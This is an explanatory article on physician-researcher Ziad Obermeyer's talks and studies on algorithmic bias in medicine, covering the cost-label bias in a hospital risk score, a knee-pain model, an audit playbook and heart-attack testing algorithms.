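# Ziad Obermeyer's interviews and talks on algorithms, bias and medicine, 2019 to 2026

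## 2019 and 2020: how he explained racial bias in a health risk score

Ziad Obermeyer is an emergency physician and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how machine learning could improve medical decisions. He became widely known in October 2019, when he and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm favoured White patients over sicker Black patients. Much of what he has since argued about AI in medicine starts from that case. He was still discussing the industry's progress since the study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

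### What the score did, and to whom

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. At *PrivacyCon 2020*, an online conference held by the US Federal Trade Commission, Obermeyer compared the service to VIP treatment, with a special phone number, nurses who visit at home and a primary care appointment the next day. The service is expensive, and a health system may look after tens or hundreds of thousands of people. So health systems buy software that gives every patient a risk score, a number used to rank patients by how likely they are to need extra care.

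In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received some background information and a prompt to consider the programme. It did not consider the rest further. In April 2023, Obermeyer said on *The Dose*, a Commonwealth Fund podcast, that the hospital ran the algorithm three times a year and that the top few per cent "automatically got in". This simplifies a little, because doctors' decisions and eligibility rules also affected enrolment, and the patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample.

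The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were in the year that the score covered. Their main measure was a count of active chronic conditions, supplemented by blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. Statisticians call this a test of calibration. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome that matters, an unbiased score satisfies E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black], so patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race.

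The score underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and his co-authors ran a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Slides by his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, give 36.1% instead of the published 46.5%.) Obermeyer has often repeated these numbers, but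 the swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody can know when the score is calculated. The 46.5% therefore measures how far the score was from an ideal, and a better algorithm would close only part of that gap.

### Why an accurate cost forecast favoured White patients

The developers had left race out of the algorithm's inputs. The bias came from its target variable, or label, which is the quantity developers train an algorithm to predict. Here it was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Insurance records don't show who will need help, so the developers used costs as a proxy for that need, because costs are easy to measure and tend to rise when people get sick.

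The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so someone who audited it against costs, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, though they ran up more costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues offered two broad explanations. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even with insurance, because of problems with transport, work or child care. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a poor relationship between doctor and patient.

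Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when comparing people who are equally ill.

In an invented example, Anna and Beth both have diabetes, heart failure and high blood pressure, equally severe. Anna lives near the hospital and saw her specialists regularly last year, so her care cost $12,000. Beth works two jobs, lives a long bus ride away and missed several appointments, so hers cost $6,000. The software forecasts that each woman's care will cost the same again, and the hospital offers a nurse to anyone with a forecast above $10,000. Anna gets the nurse and Beth does not. A year later the bills come to exactly $12,000 and $6,000, so the forecast looks perfect. A third patient, Carol, has only high blood pressure, but she sees doctors often and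 her care costs $11,000. She gets a nurse too, ahead of the much sicker Beth. The example doesn't mention race, but if Beth's circumstances are more common among Black patients, the hospital will pass over more of them.

Obermeyer had Carol's place on the list in mind when he said the algorithm was "letting healthier white patients cut in line ahead of sicker black patients". KFF Health News quoted the remark in *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) the day after the study came out.

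Obermeyer and his colleagues tested in two ways whether changing the label would help. First, they trained three new models on the hospital's own data that differed only in their label. One predicted total costs, another predicted only "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

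| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while the other columns change much less. This is the evidence for what the authors called label choice bias, which is unfairness that arises because the target variable reflects the real goal less accurately for one group than for another. The 26.7% figure is also a more realistic guide to what a working replacement might do than the 46.5% figure.

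The second attempt involved the manufacturer, which the researchers contacted only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then suggested changing only the model's label, from cost to an index that combined cost and health. In an experiment, this cut the excess to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. When the paper was written, the researchers were still working with the company, without pay, in the hope of putting improvements into a later version of the product.

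### The talks of 2019 and 2020

Obermeyer presented the work well before *Science* published it. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, a talk that Microsoft Research posted in June 2019 with an abstract but no transcript, he described the fault as a "problem formulation error". In data science, problem formulation means turning a vague aim, such as finding people who need help, into a variable that a computer can predict. The abstract gives the same figures as the paper, 17.7% and 46.5%, and attributes the bias to developers in a young field choosing proxies that were easy to get.

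KQED's radio interview that autumn, *New Study Finds Health Care Algorithm is Biased Against Black Patients*, emphasised access to care, at least in its programme notes, the only surviving written record of the interview. According to the notes, Black patients "regardless of health status" generate lower costs because they have more trouble getting care. That wording could easily suggest that Black patients cost less overall, which was not true in this sample.

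Obermeyer gave his fullest early account in a PrivacyCon talk on 21 July 2020, for which the FTC published a transcript. He slowly explained the main graph, which had the score along the bottom and illness up the side, and gave a working definition of bias based on the idea that people with the same score should have the same needs. He turned to costs only after that. He said that proxies are unavoidable and that some are biased, and gave the examples from outside medicine of arrests as a poor measure of criminality and income as a poor measure of creditworthiness.

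The developers had meant well and the hospitals that bought the software were committed to reducing disparities, but neither they nor the people using it had noticed the problem. He called this a "market failure" and asked regulators to say clearly what counts as bias, so that companies could test for it before selling their software. He said companies could do this without giving up trade secrets, because the test does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

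This is slightly at odds with the start of the talk, where he called full access to the algorithm "an enormous luxury". I think both statements hold, for different purposes.

Any hospital using the product can find the gap from the scores and the patients' later health records, which it already has, but explaining the gap required knowing what the algorithm was trained to predict.

An audience member asked how Obermeyer's team had chosen alternatives to cost. He answered that total cost combines good costs, such as insulin, with bad ones, such as amputating the toe of someone who did not take it. A model that predicts total cost cannot tell the two apart, so the team had tried predicting avoidable costs. In the abstract of *Evidence/algorithm bias*, an October 2020 talk for the ABIM Foundation, Obermeyer (2020) blamed "the conflation of health dollars with health needs" for distorting health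 policy as well as algorithms.

His figures for the scale of the problem vary, mostly because they count different things. An early version of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), included the figure of 70 million people in its full title. On *The Dose*, he said this was the company's estimate of how many people its product screens each year. For the whole family of similar products, he usually says 150 million. The *Science* paper gives "roughly 200 million", and at PrivacyCon he gave a range of 150 to 200 million. All of these are industry estimates of how many people the software scores, not counts of people who lost a place in a programme.

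### Objections to the account

In the same issue, *Science* published *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton. She praised the study for identifying the exact mechanism but objected to its language. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". Obermeyer and his co-authors had attributed Black patients' lower use of care partly to "something about the interactions" between them and the health system, and to reduced trust. Benjamin answered that the "something" was racism, and that the real problem was the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. In her view, passive and sanitised descriptions hide the people and institutions responsible.

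The criticism is fair about the paper's wording but less fair about its content, since the paper lists discrimination among the causes and cites research on how doctors perceive Black patients. Obermeyer later spoke more directly. In the podcast interview *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* (Williams, 2024), he described people whom doctors treat differently, do not take seriously and do not listen to. He did not present this as a reply to Benjamin.

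Benjamin's deeper point holds even if the vocabulary changes. A new label can send a nurse to Beth, but it doesn't remove whatever kept Beth from getting care before. A similar issue came up at PrivacyCon, after Obermeyer said that algorithms hold up a mirror to human bias and that "it's not the algorithm. It's us." Ali, a computer scientist on the same panel, liked the argument but said that people in his field use it to evade responsibility. Obermeyer agreed that biased data were no excuse, and said that a lot of work could still make the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. Benjamin went further, calling for tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, whereas existing tools assess individual patients.

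The manufacturer objected on other grounds. The paper had not named the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions "misleading". It said that cost was one of many data elements for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In a letter of 25 October 2019, which Government Technology quoted, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

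The first half of Optum's statement is correct, and Obermeyer and his colleagues had reported the same thing. They had also tested the second half. Doctors helped decide which patients enrolled, and 19.2% of those who did were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of the score, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little of the bias at this hospital, though other hospitals may have used the score differently.

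Optum's public position also fits poorly with its private conduct, since its own staff had reproduced the result. At PrivacyCon, about nine months after the "misleading" statement, Obermeyer mentioned only the cooperation and called the company "incredibly responsive and positive". In 2024 he told Williams that the technical team had been glad to learn of the problem. One member had told him they went into health care because they cared about health, and they wanted to fix the problem. Then, he said, the lawyers and risk managers became involved, and the company's response "took a turn for the worse". He said he understood why, and wished companies had a safe way to admit such mistakes. This is his account, but the replication and the public statement are both on record and are consistent with it.

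Williams also raised what she called a cynical possibility, that health plans had cared about cost all along and the algorithm did what its buyers wanted. Obermeyer said this had been his first question too, but that even an insurer interested only in profit should not choose patients by predicted cost. Patients with high predicted costs already get plenty of care, he said. The insurer can save money by helping people who are not getting care now and would otherwise need an amputation or dialysis later, which is also good for those patients.

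The January 2019 version of the study was closer to the cynic's view. According to its abstract, cost was "being appropriately optimized" "from the private perspective", and the harm came from a conflict between what health systems want and what society needs. The *Science* paper, published nine months later, already leaned toward the opposite view, suggesting that avoidable costs might be a better target for a programme meant to prevent crises.

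The paper's results give the 2024 answer some support. In the table above, the model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, so a buyer hoping to prevent expensive emergencies was using a somewhat worse tool. But the model trained on illness, which raised the Black share most, captured 18.2%, slightly less than the total-cost model, so the interests of patients and insurers overlap only partly. Obermeyer's claim also covers the effects of intervening and costs that may arise years later. The study compared forecasts with a single year's costs and did not test whether sending a nurse to patients like Beth would save an insurer money.

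## 2021 and 2022: what an algorithm is told to predict, and how to check it

Through 2021 Obermeyer kept discussing the risk score, but increasingly as one example of a general fault. Santa Clara University's *Asking Algorithms (and Ourselves) the Right Questions* (2021), the abstract of an online lecture he gave that May, starts outside medicine, with decisions about which prisoners to release and which job applicants to hire. People understand at once what "the sickest patients" means, but algorithms are "incredibly literal" and can only deal with a particular variable in a particular dataset.

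Obermeyer's talk *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, for the United Nations' AI for Good series, was listed in October 2021 and survives as an abstract. In it, he called the choice of label, the variable an algorithm is trained to predict, a major but fixable way for bias to get into algorithms. No dataset has a variable called "get sick", as he later put it on the Commonwealth Fund podcast. Sickness is spread across blood pressure, kidney function, hospital stays and prescriptions, so developers pick one convenient number to stand in for all of it.

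The same month, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021), he told a health policy audience to be angry at themselves and not at the algorithm, which had done what people told it to do. What people tell an algorithm to do also expresses their values. If they measure health by cost, only the needs of people who get to a doctor count. His second example involved no machine learning. It was the CARES Act, the 2020 US pandemic relief law, which gave hospitals money in proportion to their revenue.

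### The knee study

Since a bad choice of label can introduce bias, choosing a better one might reduce it. Obermeyer's main example is a study of knee pain led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson and published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2021. According to the show notes for Actium Health's *Color Code Podcast*, he presented the biased risk score alongside a case of AI correcting an injustice.

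The study began with the unexplained finding that Black patients report more knee pain than White patients even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. In Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* (2021), Obermeyer said that when an X-ray looks normal, the doctor may suspect stress or depression and not send the patient to an orthopaedic surgeon. But the X-ray might contain a cause of pain that the standard grading misses.

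Pierson, Obermeyer and their co-authors used data from a study, funded by the National Institutes of Health, of 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays at up to five visits and answered questions that gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. The team trained a neural network to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray, whereas developers would usually train one to reproduce the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 2,877 of the participants and tested it on the other 1,295.

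They then asked how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among people with equally severe disease. They fitted

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity

where *b* is the gap left over. They did this once with the radiologist's grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction.

| Gap in pain score between | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologist's grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
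| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| People without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's prediction for 43%. On a slide in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer fairly describes the network's share as "nearly half the pain gap", though more than half remains unexplained.

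He simplified the method. On Science Friday he presented a choice between training the algorithm to listen to the doctor and training it to listen to the patient. The network did some of both. Its main task was to predict pain, but during training it also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the standard grade, and it was penalised for errors on both:

(pain error)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

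The weight λ sets how much the second part counts. The extra tasks steered the network towards medically meaningful features of the knee, so the radiologists helped to train a network that later outperformed their grade.

He also called the diversity of the patients "the secret" of the result. The researchers had tested this by training one network without any Black patients and others on equally large but diverse samples. The first accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, and the others averaged 4.9 times as much. Changing the label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and diverse data roughly doubled the benefit.

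His history of the grading scale needs a small correction too. Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*, set out the five grades that radiologists still use. Obermeyer traces them to studies of coal miners in Lancashire, whom he called "largely white and male" on the radio in 2021 and "all white and male" on the Commonwealth Fund podcast two years later. Kellgren had studied rheumatism at a colliery in north-west England before he worked on the scale. But Obermeyer noted on a slide that the original studies made "no mention of subjects' race, sex", so "all white and male" is an inference, though a very plausible one for English miners of that period.

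It is less clear how far the finding should change treatment. Doctors tend to offer knee replacement to people with both severe pain and severe visible disease. When the researchers replaced the radiologist's measure of severity with the network's, the share of Black patients' knees that met both conditions rose from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons decide and could not tell whether the extra patients would benefit.

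Another slide contains the argument that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee. This is slightly too strong. The researchers checked that the network was not simply recognising race, income or body weight, but they could not identify what it was responding to. Its predictions also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grade. That is enough to compare groups, but the predictions are a poor guide to whether a particular person's knee hurts.

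### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

In June 2021, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned the lesson into instructions for executives, technical staff and regulators in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Drawing on work with dozens of organisations, they distinguished two sources of bias. Sometimes an algorithm has the right target but predicts it less accurately for some groups. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its makers calibrated it mostly on White patients. More often, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm had the wrong target.

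Their procedure has four steps. The first is to list every algorithm in use. They define an algorithm as any quantitative information meant to inform a decision, which includes simple bedside scores as well as machine learning. They suggest interviewing staff and searching the medical records system for words such as "score" and "risk", since few organisations already keep such a list. They say a senior executive, whom they call a steward, should be responsible for it.

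In the second step, staff write down what each algorithm actually predicts (its actual target) and what it ought to predict (its ideal target). This can take some detective work. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a population health team says that the software predicts "risk", and only the vendor's promotional material reveals that it predicts next year's costs. The authors found similar mismatches elsewhere:

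| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap may be unfair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department triage | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating, plus the resources a patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Forecasts of missed appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some people face more barriers to attending |
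| Forecasts of new disease | Falling ill | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding depends on the doctor, hospital and insurer |

Staff then draw two graphs, each with the score on the horizontal axis and a separate line for each group. The vertical axis shows the actual target in the first graph and the ideal target in the second. The cost algorithm passes the first test but fails the second. An automated check can't replace the second graph, because a person has to decide what its vertical axis should measure.

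The third step is to retrain the algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target. If that isn't possible, the alternatives are to collect better data or stop using the algorithm. The fourth step is to make this process permanent, with written documentation, regular audits, a safe way for staff to report concerns and a team under the steward.

Obermeyer and his coauthors argue that leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent bias, since the cost algorithm was biased without using race. If the target is right, including race may improve the prediction. They also cite a legal parallel, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had used height and weight as proxies for strength when hiring guards.

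The playbook was also meant for regulators. Emily Bembeneck, a co-author, described it in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* as a blueprint for future regulation. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* proposed that regulators ask what information an algorithm should ideally provide, and whether it does so accurately, both overall and for protected groups. According to the article, regulators know that a toaster should not catch fire but have no comparable standard for an algorithm.

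### What organisations made of it

Obermeyer shortens the playbook when he describes it aloud. When Williams asked him in 2024 for the "four-part strategy", he told her to list the algorithms, ask which variable each one predicts, and check performance overall and by group. He left out retraining, and touched on the steward only by saying that a list helps executives take control. On the Commonwealth Fund podcast a year earlier, he had included putting someone in charge. He probably hadn't changed his mind about retraining, since earlier in the 2024 interview he had briefly mentioned working with the manufacturer on a less biased version.

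He also told Williams that the check is neither "rocket science or brain surgery". The graph is easy to draw, but deciding what to put on it can be hard, as the triage case in the playbook illustrates. Emergency doctors and nurses first listed conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes that they could find in the hospital's records. They had to do this before they could show that the existing triage system caught critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

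Obermeyer said in 2023 that most organisations did not have a list of their algorithms, and that nobody was responsible for them. He compared this to Silicon Valley Bank, which had recently collapsed after months without a chief risk officer. When his team suggested making the list and measuring performance, nobody objected in principle, but the reaction at "a hundred percent of the places" was that it sounded like a lot of work. He answered that it probably should be, given how many people the decisions affect.

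He had a blunter argument for the reluctant, telling Jercich in December 2021 that "ignorance is a very bad look in this area" (*UC Berkeley's Ziad Obermeyer is optimistic about algorithms*). He said some organisations had defended themselves by pointing out that they held no data on race, and that regulators and state law enforcement had reacted badly.

### What the checks can miss

The evidence that costs are a biased label is strong, and the knee study is a good second case. The larger claim, that label choice is the most common source of bias in health algorithms, rests mainly on the authors' own experience. The playbook rates the risk of bias as "high" for all six of its examples, but those ratings are hypotheses that staff are supposed to test in the next step. For triage, the authors report a disparity but not its size.

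Obermeyer's later accounts of audits also give few numbers. He told Jercich that his team had found bias "almost everywhere we've looked". In 2023 he said that every cost-predicting algorithm they had examined at several insurers was biased, and that the 2019 remedy had worked there too, but then added "or what we would expect them to work", so it is unclear how many insurers changed their software and measured the result. Many of the organisations had approached him after the publicity over the *Science* paper to find out whether their algorithms were biased, so they are not a random sample. Some of his contacts with the industry were paid, and the Brookings article discloses speaking or consulting fees from the insurers Anthem and Independence Blue Cross, among others.

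A harder problem arises when the measure of need has the same gaps as the label. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 adults, 200 of whom have high blood sugar. In the first, 800 people have had a blood test, and in the second only 400. If the people tested are typical of their neighbours, the records will show 160 cases in the first and 80 in the second. A model that counts everyone without a test as healthy will put the risk at 16% and 8%, when it is 20% in both. An auditor who compares those forecasts with the same records will find nothing wrong.

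Obermeyer and colleagues described how one partner was dealing with this difficulty. The partner trained its model only on people who had been tested, which in the example would give the correct 20% for both neighbourhoods. It then planned to send home testing kits to the untested people whom the model rated most at risk. Early results suggested that these people were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

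The method works only if people who get tested resemble those who don't. If residents of the second neighbourhood see a doctor only when they already feel ill, the model will overestimate the risk there. The kits would expose that error, but only people with high scores receive them, so they cannot show how many cases the model missed among everyone else.

The authors admit that their preferred measures have a milder form of the same flaw, since a patient has to seek care before anyone can diagnose a chronic condition or take a blood pressure reading. They recommend checking several measures against one another. If sick Black patients are less likely than sick white patients to have a diagnosis, the 2019 study probably understated how much sicker Black patients were at a given score.

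There is also more than one way to measure fairness. Obermeyer told the 2021 policy audience that regulators could hold an algorithm to "one simple metric", whether equal scores mean equal needs. For triage, the playbook focuses instead on how often the system misses critical conditions in each group, because a quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing a heart attack can be fatal. The two measures can give different results, so someone has to choose the measure as well as the target. A score may mean the same thing for Black and White patients and still miss more of the sick patients in one group, if their illness is harder to predict.

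Obermeyer often describes the remedy as a matter of small technical choices, but an expert panel's later principles had a different emphasis. In Medical Xpress' *Guiding principles to address bias in health care algorithms* (2023), Marshall Chin of the University of Chicago said that bias is not "merely a mechanical or technical issue" and that developers, users, the industry and regulators must all make conscious decisions to prevent it. The playbook's fourth step is consistent with his view, and it is the step that organisations without anyone in charge were least ready to take.

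### The same question for ChatGPT

In the 2024 interview with Williams, Obermeyer applied his question to chatbots. He said there is always a variable, even for ChatGPT, which he called "a word predictor", trained to produce words "that humans think are good words". This was a fair summary of how developers made such systems at the time. They first trained a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjusted it towards answers that people rated highly. His description is now incomplete, because developers have since added a lot of training on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming.

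He did not develop the point, but label choice bias could arise here too. People's ratings are a proxy for whether an answer is correct or useful, and a patient may rate reassurance above an accurate warning. If most raters come from one group, the answers they prefer may also suit other groups less well. The playbook's graph is harder to draw for a chatbot, because it gives each patient a paragraph of advice rather than a numerical risk score. An auditor would first have to decide what makes the advice good, and then find a way to score it.

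## 2023 and 2024: access to health data and tools that help doctors decide

In 2023 and 2024 Obermeyer still told audiences about the risk score, but he also asked why medicine had so few algorithms worth using. He told Williams in March 2024 that his own visit to the doctor that morning had felt much like one 20 years earlier. He had made a similar complaint the previous summer in a podcast interview, NEJM AI's *The Double-Edged Sword of AI, with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* (2023). Shaywitz, who quoted the interview at length in *Lessons For Biopharma from a Healthcare AI Pioneer*, wrote that Obermeyer saw "a certain lack of ambition" in how people were using AI and feared it would merely fine-tune a system built around billing. Obermeyer's most detailed example of a better use was a tool for deciding whom to test for a heart attack.

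### Needless tests and missed heart attacks

Emergency doctors learn early in their training that they must not miss a heart attack. But the symptoms can be as mild as nausea or shortness of breath, and testing everyone who has them would be too expensive. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. A stress test, which makes the heart work harder while doctors monitor it, is cheaper and safer, but a patient who tests positive still needs catheterisation.

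In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients tested, 14.6% later had a blockage treated with a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery.

The model used only information available at triage, which excluded the ECG and anything else that came later. Its 16,405 variables included the patient's age, the main symptom the nurse recorded, and the previous two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers trained the model on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest.

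Obermeyer told Williams that the algorithm "learns from the test result". In an October talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) contrasted this with the common practice of training medical AI to reproduce doctors' opinions, which also reproduces their errors. The label was actually whether a tested patient received a stent or bypass within ten days, so it still contained some human judgement. If cardiologists treat too readily, this label makes testing look more useful than it is. This bias would hide needless tests, so it cannot explain why the study found so many.

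To find those tests, the researchers sorted the tested patients by predicted risk. In simplified form, a test is worth doing if

chance of a positive result × (value of treatment − cost of treatment) > cost of the test

Suppose a test costs $5,000 and treating a blockage is worth $50,000 more than it costs. Testing then makes sense only for people with more than a 10% chance of a positive result. The average cost of testing at this hospital, $89,714 per year of life saved, looks like reasonable value, but the cost was $46,017 for the fifth of tested patients at highest risk and $1.35 million for the fifth at lowest risk.

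Obermeyer told Williams that following the algorithm would cut "about two thirds" of the tests, slightly more than the paper's figure of 62.4%. That figure assumes the hospital would refuse to pay more than $150,000 per year of life, a common cut-off. With a higher limit, it would drop fewer tests. Obermeyer also described the tests as "never going to be positive", an overstatement, since about 1% of tests found a blockage even among the tenth of patients at lowest risk.

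The total number of tests would also fall by less than two-thirds, because the algorithm recommends some new ones. In the preferred estimate on Obermeyer's slides, the hospital would keep 38% of its old tests and add new ones equal to 16% of the old total, so it would do 54% as many as before.

The new tests are for patients whom doctors overlook. These patients are harder to identify because nobody knows what a test would have shown, and the doctor may have had good reasons not to order one. When the researchers added ECG recordings to the model, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG. The original model had exaggerated their risk, so a high predicted risk did not prove that the doctor was wrong not to test them.

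The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test once the risk reaches 2%. The highest-risk group was tiny, but groups with rates above 2% together made up 6.9% of untested patients.

A doctor with even a slight suspicion of heart trouble will order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. In the highest of four risk bands, 19.1% of patients had neither a heart-attack test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these untested patients went on to have a serious heart problem or die. Their doctors probably missed the danger, rather than seeing it and judging the patients too frail for treatment.

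The best evidence comes from a natural experiment. Staff on some triage shifts happened to send more patients for testing than staff on others. Across all patients, the shift made no detectable difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die in the following year. This is direct evidence that testing more high-risk patients saves lives, though it doesn't cover patients who wouldn't have been tested on any shift.

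The researchers estimated that the number of patients doctors missed was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number already tested. The slides use the lowest estimate. At the highest estimate, the hospital would do more tests than before. The researchers found the same two kinds of error in national Medicare claims, where 52.6% of tests were poor value and the number of missed patients was at least 17.9% of the number tested.

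Doctors seem to make both errors because their picture of risk is too simple. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Rewarding hospitals for testing less could backfire, because doctors who order fewer tests skip valuable ones as well as wasteful ones.

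### A trial still without results

On the Commonwealth Fund podcast in April 2023, Obermeyer announced a randomised trial with Providence, a large health system on the West Coast. He explained that hospital records can show that doctors make mistakes, but not whether doctors would use the algorithm or whether patients would benefit. His team was rebuilding the algorithm inside Providence's data systems and would then introduce it in some of Providence's hospitals, chosen at random. He noted that society insists on this kind of evidence for drugs but not for algorithms.

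The team does not appear to have published any results. NIH's *Project 1* (2024), a grant summary, describes a randomised trial of such a tool, called HEARTSPOT, in an unnamed "large health system". The grant runs until August 2029. An undated project page from NBER, the economic research organisation that received the grant, also describes the trial as still to come. The grant focuses mainly on patients with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias. The original study excluded people with known dementia, so the trial will be the first test of the tool in this group as well as a check on the original findings.

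Two trials of other tools suggest that success is far from certain. ReachMD reported on MARS-ED, a trial in a Dutch emergency department of a machine-learning score that predicted outcomes well (0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose scores they could see. They saw the score after forming a preliminary plan, whereas HEARTSPOT is meant to reach them as they decide, which may help. Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024) reported on a trial in which decision support did not improve patients' outcomes. Among patients sent straight home, 0.86% died or had a heart attack within 30 days when doctors had the support, compared with 1.1% under usual care, which established only that the support was no worse.

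### Why the data are hard to get

The heart-attack study used records from the Boston hospital where Obermeyer worked as a doctor. Researchers without such a connection can wait years. In February 2023 he said on *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review, that he spent much of his research time "pleading" for data. When doctoral students asked to work on health, he would start adding them to the data agreements, and by the time the paperwork was done they had "a job at Facebook or wherever". He told Williams that money did not solve the problem either. He knew of start-ups that had spent their first big round of investment while waiting for a hospital to sign an agreement and deliver data.

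Access to health data also affects who benefits from algorithms. Obermeyer told Williams that most published health algorithms come from Palo Alto, Boston and Rochester, Minnesota, where a few famous academic hospitals are located. Their patients do not represent the rest of the country. A hospital whose records are not online cannot use the resulting algorithms, even if they would work for its patients. His own heart-attack model also relies on unrepresentative patients, and the Medicare analysis only partly addresses this because insurance claims contain much less detail.

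Researchers can get national data on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people, from one place. For data on Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, they have to go to each state, which Obermeyer called "a 50 stop process". He thought this especially wasteful because Medicaid offers more chances to prevent illness, while many Medicare patients are already sick.

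Obermeyer accepts that opening up health data carries a privacy risk that nobody can reduce to zero, although he thinks careful handling can make it very small. He argues that leaving data unused also does harm, which is harder to see. For example, an algorithm might have identified some of the people who will die of sudden cardiac arrest tomorrow a year in advance, but nobody attributes their deaths to a lack of data.

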